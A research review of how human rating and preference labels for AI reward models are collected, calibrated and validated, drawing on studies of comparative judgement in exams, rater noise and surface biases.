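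To test the method, 46 paid annotators with degrees in the relevant subjects graded 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.54 before calibration and 0.80 after. Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, so the whole improvement came from correcting the constants and units. The units needed correcting too because $\tau_j$ varied about threefold between queries.

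The calibrated scores ranked a document that the annotators found useful above one they didn't 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmark's existing labels. In 185 cases, the two sets of labels disagreed about which of two search systems was better and one of them matched the annotators' verdict. The calibrated scores matched it in 72% of those cases, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

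The annotators' own questions resembled the rubric by design, which probably raised these figures. Schmidt and colleagues also used an AI judge and didn't train a reward model. They suggest that a rubric shared across prompts could calibrate preferences between chatbot answers in the same way. This would work only if each question were about equally demanding for code, poems and medical advice. Graded exemplars could also calibrate these preferences, much as a few rated paintings fixed the scale in the study of Chinese painting.

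### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

HelpSteer2-Preference was built to compare the formats as training data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on people's ratings and preferences for the same answers and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
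| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into preferences | 92.9% |

With 2,985 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted preferences is too small to be meaningful. Agreement between raters before filtering was also nearly the same in the two formats. Discarding the strength of the preferences seems to have lowered scores by more than the difference between the two formats. A further adjustment raised the best model from 93.7% to 94.1%, but the team picked versions of each model partly by their RewardBench scores, so small differences may be due to chance.

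Real preferences improved the ratings-trained model and converted ratings didn't, which suggests that people's direct comparisons contained information that their scores didn't. A second experiment supports this. The team trained a language model directly on each kind of preference and had an AI judge compare its answers with a baseline's. The model won 38.1% of comparisons before this training, 40.4% after training on real preferences, and 32.6% after training on converted ratings. A developer who plans to train on preferences should therefore collect them directly.

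RewardBench compares only answers to the same prompt, so its scores don't reflect the advantage ratings have in fixing the constants. On this evidence, ratings work as well as preferences for comparing answers to the same prompt, which is the task preferences are meant for, and ratings also support cut-offs.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two ways for a model to learn from the same labels. One method fits the scores, and the other fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. Taking differences removes anything that affects all the answers to a prompt equally, which would include the severity of a rater who scored them all. But it discards useful information when the scores are sound and few of the answers really differ. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods and conclude that neither is always better.

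They then tested both on 1,000 prompts with scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, learning from differences led to better choices of answer. With 512, it cut the average loss in quality from imperfect choices by 10% to 24%. Human datasets typically have two to four answers per prompt, far fewer than the number at which differences had a clear advantage. Because the scores came from reward models, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of human severity.

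### Fewer good labels or more noisy ones?

More reliable labels led to better reward models in the two studies that varied reliability, though neither varied it by changing the rating format. Wang and colleagues' reward model reached 93.7% accuracy when trained on the filtered labels. Restoring the most disputed pairs lowered accuracy to 92.7%, and then using every label for each pair, instead of the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3%. The smaller, filtered dataset therefore gave better results, but only by one or two standard errors.

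Sun and colleagues ran simulations with 5,000 to 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%. Reward models got worse as errors increased. Bradley-Terry did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, a simpler method that treats each answer separately and predicts whether it won held up better.

Error rates that high are realistic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. They model a rater who judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random, so that answer A wins with probability

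$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning a careful judgment. If $\eta$ is 0.6, random picking reverses one label in five. That is also the error rate implied by the ten people who rejudged their own comparisons after three days. For two answers of similar quality, the information in each label falls by a factor of $\eta^2$:

| Labels reversed | Information kept per label | Labels needed, compared with careful ones |
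|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 38% | 6% | 17 times |

By this calculation, 40,000 labels with 34% reversed are about as useful as 5,000 with 5% reversed. If careless raters reverse 20% of their labels and checking their work costs nothing, careful raters are better value when they cost less than 2.8 times as much.

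Paying three careless raters to label the same pair is less useful than paying each to label a different, similar pair. Both give the same amount of information, but three pairs cover more prompts. Reducing three labels on one pair to a majority vote also loses a quarter of their information when the answers are close in quality. Both points assume that raters' errors are random. If some pairs are confusing enough to mislead most raters, dropping those pairs may help more than adding labels, which could explain the gain from filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference.

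Random errors also shrink the gaps between scores, just as inconsistent judges shorten Thurstone's scale. If random picking reverses one label in five, the gap between A and C falls from 2.2 logits to 1.05. If raters are more careless on long technical answers than on short ones, both the zero and the unit of the scale will vary between prompts. Subtracting a reference's score corrects only the zero, so correcting the unit requires at least two exemplars of known quality for each prompt, or a rubric.

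## Can raters agree and still give the wrong label?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. One answer shows neat steps, but adds 20% to £80 and gets £96. The other is just "£100", which is correct because 80% of £100 is £80.

Now suppose that 60% of raters check the arithmetic when a form asks them to score each answer for accuracy, but only 10% check it when the form asks for a quick choice of the better answer. Raters who check prefer the correct answer, and everyone else prefers the neat one:

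| | Accuracy scores | Quick choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer the correct answer | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that two raters agree | 52% | 82% |
| Kappa, over many such pairs in random order | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Chance that a majority of nine raters is right | 73% | under 0.1% |

The quick choice gives far better agreement and the wrong label, and extra raters only make the wrong label more certain.

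These percentages are hypothetical. Comparing answers doesn't necessarily narrow what raters notice. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers had to see human stories beside GPT-2's to notice that GPT-2's wandered off the subject. So a developer has to measure a format's effect on validity separately from its effect on agreement.

### Is agreement among experts enough?

Some advocates of comparative judgment (CJ) have come close to treating agreement as validity. In 2009 Alastair Pollitt asked what better evidence of validity there could be than many judges agreeing on which piece of work was better. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs call this the "intrinsic validity" argument in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*. The argument is that experts without a rubric judge the work directly, so their pooled view is the best available definition of quality.

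Their main objection is that hardly anyone defines "expert". Pollitt suggested that parents, politicians and journalists could try judging too, and that organisers might leave out their judgments if these were "misfits". By that rule, an expert is anyone who agrees with the other judges, so agreement among the experts proves very little.

Kelly and colleagues also point to McMahon and Jones's study of answers about a chemistry experiment, in which students and teachers each produced a scale. The reliabilities were almost the same, at 0.89 for students and 0.87 for teachers. But the students gave more weight to recalling facts and the teachers to explaining the science, and the reliability figures don't show which group to believe.

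Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied that they had never relied on intrinsic validity, which they agreed would be a weak basis for reforming exams. They had tested validity in three ways:

- **Convergent validity:** do the scores correlate with other measures of the same thing? Correlations with established maths tests were generally modest, though the tests themselves often performed poorly. Correlations with marks were positive and often high.
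- **Divergent validity:** are the scores unrelated to things they shouldn't measure? Secondary pupils' numeracy predicted their CJ scores in maths, and their writing skills did not. Among primary pupils, both did.
- **Content validity:** do raters reward the right features? After judging one maths exam, experts said that originality and formal notation had counted in a script's favour, and that errors and untidy presentation had counted against it.

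The divergent tests are the most direct check on whether raters agree because they respond to the same irrelevant qualities, and the results are mixed. Raters judging younger children's maths seem to have rewarded good writing as well. Untidy presentation isn't a mathematical fault either. High correlations with marks can't rule out a shared bias, because the examiners who gave the marks may also favour tidy work.

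In a later paper, *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, Jones (2024) accepted the point about misfits. He would remove an expert's judgments only in rare cases, such as when the expert finished suspiciously quickly. He also acknowledged that advocates of CJ, including himself, had written most of the research on it.

### What raters notice when they compare texts

In *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues (2018) asked 27 Flemish teachers to explain their choices between students' essays. Of 596 explanations, 61% mentioned organisation and 59% mentioned argument. Nearly half mentioned spelling, references, layout or similar matters, but only 1% mentioned these alone.

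That is encouraging, but people may not know what swayed them, or may prefer not to admit it. Whitehouse (2012), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, found that teachers explained their choices in the language of the official marking schemes. The teachers may have applied those standards or only used their language to justify a quick impression.

Raters also differ in what they look for. Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, identified four kinds of rater, as described in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*. All four concentrated on argument and organisation, but some also cared about other things, such as language or the use of sources. Lesterhuis and colleagues argue that a mixture of raters gives the most valid scores, which is a reason to keep some raters whom a misfit check would remove.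 However, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025), in *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, had crowdsourced, community-recruited and trained raters compare the same 25 essays, and concluded from the raters' comments that the three scales were not equally valid.

An experiment gives better evidence than explanations do. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, took 40 exam scripts in physical education and changed one feature of each that should not affect its mark. Ten experienced examiners then ranked scripts in packs of four, and each examiner saw either the original or the altered version of a script. There were ten scripts for each feature, and the exam was out of 60. The intervals here follow from the published standard errors:

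| Change to the script | Effect, in marks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 |
| More readable handwriting | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 |
| Fewer crossings-out and insertions | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 |

Chambers and Cunningham took the last two rows as a sign that spelling and appearance don't influence examiners. But with only ten scripts per row, the intervals are wide enough to include effects nearly as large as the one for handwriting, or larger.

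The effect of blanks is better supported, because an earlier experiment by Bramley also suggested it. A blank and a wrong answer both score zero under the marking scheme, yet these examiners, who had all marked the exam before, ranked scripts with blanks lower than scripts with wrong answers. Raters may treat an AI system's admission that it doesn't know something like a blank, and so prefer an invented answer. This is a guess based on exam scripts, but a developer could easily test it.

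### Law essays: reliable rankings of the wrong quality?

The features in that experiment were clearly irrelevant to the mark. Clear structure and readable prose are harder to classify, because they are part of good writing but can also hide weak reasoning. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) studied this with 107 exam papers from two law courses at a Norwegian university. One examiner had already graded each paper in the usual way. Nine examiners then made 90 comparisons each, using adaptive pairing, and course coordinators divided the resulting rankings into grades.

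Scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law. Over 90% of papers got a grade within one step of the original, but fewer than half got exactly the same grade. To see what lay behind the differences, an independent examiner reviewed the papers that had moved by one grade:

| Fluency and readability | Moved up under CJ | Moved down under CJ |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 13 | 0 |
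| Neutral | 9 | 8 |
| Poor | 4 | 17 |

Papers with a clear structure also tended to move up. This examiner probably knew which papers had moved up and which had moved down, because they were looking for patterns in each group. Knowing this could have led them to exaggerate the contrast.

Six papers had CJ grades that differed from their original grades by two or more. The independent examiner and a course coordinator each regraded these papers without consulting the earlier grades. The average of their two grades was closer to the original grade than to the CJ grade each time, though in one case only just. One paper that got an A under CJ had an almost schematic structure and superficial legal reasoning, and the reviewers gave it a strong D and a weak C. But the reviewers graded in the conventional way, so they may have shared the original examiners' habits as well as their standards.

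Speed may be part of the explanation. Four of the five climate law examiners took a median of about a minute and a half or less per comparison, and two of them took 18 to 24 seconds. The papers ran from about 1,000 to 3,000 words, so reading two of the shortest would take about eight minutes. Each examiner saw a paper about three times on average and could remember some of it, but several admitted they read only parts of the papers. AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, a guide from an English exam board, warns that skimming is unlikely to be the best way to judge a long essay.

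Slower judging didn't clearly solve the problem. The tax law examiners had to justify each choice in writing, and their median times ranged from 2 to 22 minutes. Yet their results agreed less well with the original grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 compared with 0.79 for climate law. The tax papers were longer and the exam was different, so the comparison can't settle whether written reasons help, and a developer can't assume that they do.

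### Citations, length and confidence in AI outputs

Surface features also predict people's preferences between AI outputs, but in the best recent data the effects are small. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices between AI answers to scientific questions. The raters were 102 researchers who could look up the cited papers. The analysis estimated how much the chance of winning changed when one answer exceeded the other by an extra standard deviation on a feature, with the other features held constant:

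| Feature of the answer | Change in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 points |

People preferred answers with fewer citations but more varied sources. A second dataset of 169 choices showed the same pattern, and its raters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

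These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have put people off. Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the cited papers supported the claims. The length result is evidence against the common belief that people always prefer longer answers. Two of the four AI judges in the study did strongly prefer longer answers, so replacing people with AI judges may introduce a bias that the people didn't have.

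A small bias can still matter in training because, unlike random error, it doesn't average out over thousands of labels. Near an even choice, 3.5 points is about 0.14 logits, far less than the random error in a single label. If the effect stays linear, a model that learns to move three standard deviations in the favoured direction gains 0.42 logits, enough to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good answer.

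A confident tone could sway people in the same way, especially when they can't check the facts. Hou and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and the examiners' dislike of blanks is only indirect evidence for this effect.

### Should developers remove inconsistent raters?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic problem that some labels may not express a preference at all. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a "non-attitude". People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer.

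In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by 15 points or more. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. But they separated the two largely by whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so the split depends on their reading of it.

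In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Some verdicts would change whoever was removed. If five raters split three to two and a developer drops two of them at random, the majority reverses 30% of the time. Random removal wouldn't explain the 13-point gap, though, and there are at least three possible explanations for that:

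1. **Carelessness.** Random scores average 50, so careless raters would seem lenient on harmful prompts. They would also seem harsh on harmless ones.
2. **A real difference of opinion.** People who see arguments on both sides may be both more permissive and less consistent. They would give lower scores to harmful and harmless prompts alike.
3. **An effect of the scale.** Someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 can hardly be inconsistent. In that case the filter would favour raters who draw the fewest distinctions.

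Removing raters corrects errors in the first case, discards real disagreement in the second and may lower the quality of the labels in the third. Comparing the two groups' scores on clearly harmless prompts would help distinguish the first two cases. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against simple carelessness as the cause. They also found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude the views of one social group.

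Filtering out raters who fail consistency tests can't catch everyone who gives invalid labels. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "useful to someone in distress", will pass every consistency test. It is also unclear whether filtering improves a reward model.

A gentler option than removing inconsistent raters is to have them judge some items again. Someone who scores two wordings of the same request at 100 and 0 is wrong at least once, but the average of several attempts may still reflect a real opinion. Removing that person also discards their consistent judgments.

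### What could go wrong with exemplars?

Exemplars give raters a shared standard, so any fault in the exemplars can lead raters to make the same error. Experiments on graded exemplars mostly measured severity and agreement, so several of the risks of using exemplars are still conjecture.

Raters might **favour answers that resemble the exemplar**. Listening tests offer indirect evidence that they do, since people seem to penalise synthetic voices for sounding different from the reference recording. The little evidence on graded exemplars of writing suggests they don't. In Bouwer and colleagues' experiment on school letters, scores given with exemplars correlated almost perfectly with overall scores given without them, after correction for random error. But this result may not apply to chatbot answers, because good ones can differ in length, structure and tone, while letters about the same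 sweets promotion are much alike anyway.

Raters may also **penalise good answers that differ in kind from the exemplars**. If the top exemplar is a detailed explanation, they may mark down a two-line answer that solves the problem. Osborn Popp and colleagues found that the rank order of pupils' work changed when a different set of exemplars was used. This fits the worry, but different raters used each set, so the change may partly reflect the raters.

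A developer could test for both risks by choosing two sets of exemplars at the same quality levels, one concise and one detailed, and assigning raters to them at random. Suppose the average scores were:

| | Concise exemplars | Detailed exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Detailed answers | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Each kind of answer scores 0.4 points higher when its style matches the exemplars. If one group of raters were stricter, both scores in its column would fall equally, and the difference between the rows would stay the same.

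The usual remedy is to show several exemplars at each level, so raters can see that a 4 may be short or long. Three exemplars for each of five levels makes 15 texts to learn. That is feasible for a long project, since the teachers in Humphry and Heldsinger's study worked with 17. But it is a lot to ask of crowdworkers who judge only a few answers.

Exemplars can also **import the views of whoever chose them**. The students and teachers in the chemistry study could each have built a reliable benchmark scale, and every later rater would then have inherited that group's idea of a good answer. The following calculation shows why the number of choosers matters. Suppose each person's standard for a certain kind of answer differs from the general view with a variance of 1, and each judgment adds noise with a variance of 1. Ten raters judge the answer, and those with exemplars follow them exactly:

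| Source of the standard | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Each rater's own standard | (1 + 1)/10 = 0.20 |
| Exemplars set by one person | 1 + 1/10 = 1.10 |
| Exemplars set by a panel of 20 | 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15 |

Exemplars from one person raise agreement among the raters while making the average score much less accurate. A panel fixes the inaccuracy only if its members' biases differ. Twenty people from the same office may share the same biases, so a developer should have different groups place the exemplars and check whether the groups agree on the order.

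Finally, exemplars go out of date. Egelandsdal and Færstad consider fixed exemplars impractical in many university courses because the exam questions change every semester. New AI models may also produce outputs better than the top exemplar, though we can only guess how quickly this distorts scores.

Doing without exemplars also has drawbacks. In the law study, a coordinator took nearly ten hours to divide the tax law ranking into grades, and the result depended heavily on where the boundaries fell. With the chosen boundaries, the share of papers that moved up was 12.5 percentage points lower than the share that moved down. Shifting every boundary by two places in one direction widened this gap to 25 points, while shifting them two places the other way made the share that moved up 6 points higher than the share that moved down.

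Mixing old exemplars, without their scores, into new batches can help detect ageing. Jones describes an exercise in New Zealand in which researchers put exemplars from the grade boundaries among the students' work and used the exemplars' positions to set the new grades. If current raters place an exemplar well below its recorded level, either their standards have risen since the panel scored it or the panel was wrong.

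### Checking labels against known answers

None of these precautions would catch an error that the panel and the raters share. To catch one, a developer needs some test questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, like the price of the coat. The correct answer should be the more fluent one in half of the test pairs and the less fluent one in the rest.

Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 95% of the first kind of pair and 55% of the second. In logits, those figures are 2.94 and 0.20. If correctness and fluency simply add together, as in a Bradley-Terry model, then

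$$\text{correctness} = \frac{2.94 + 0.20}{2} = 1.57, \qquad \text{fluency} = \frac{2.94 - 0.20}{2} = 1.37$$

These raters would be giving fluency almost as much weight as correctness. The overall accuracy of 75% would not show this, and neither would accuracy on the easier pairs alone. The developer can run the same test with and without exemplars to see whether an increase in agreement comes from more attention to correctness or to style.

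Raters may be more careful with questions that obviously have a right answer, so hidden tests should look like ordinary prompts. Even then, the tests cover only the aspects of quality that someone can verify. A letter of condolence has no answer key, so the best available check is to have people with more time or relevant experience judge the same letters. Two groups can each agree among themselves and still choose opposite winners, as Jha found with crowdworkers and experts.
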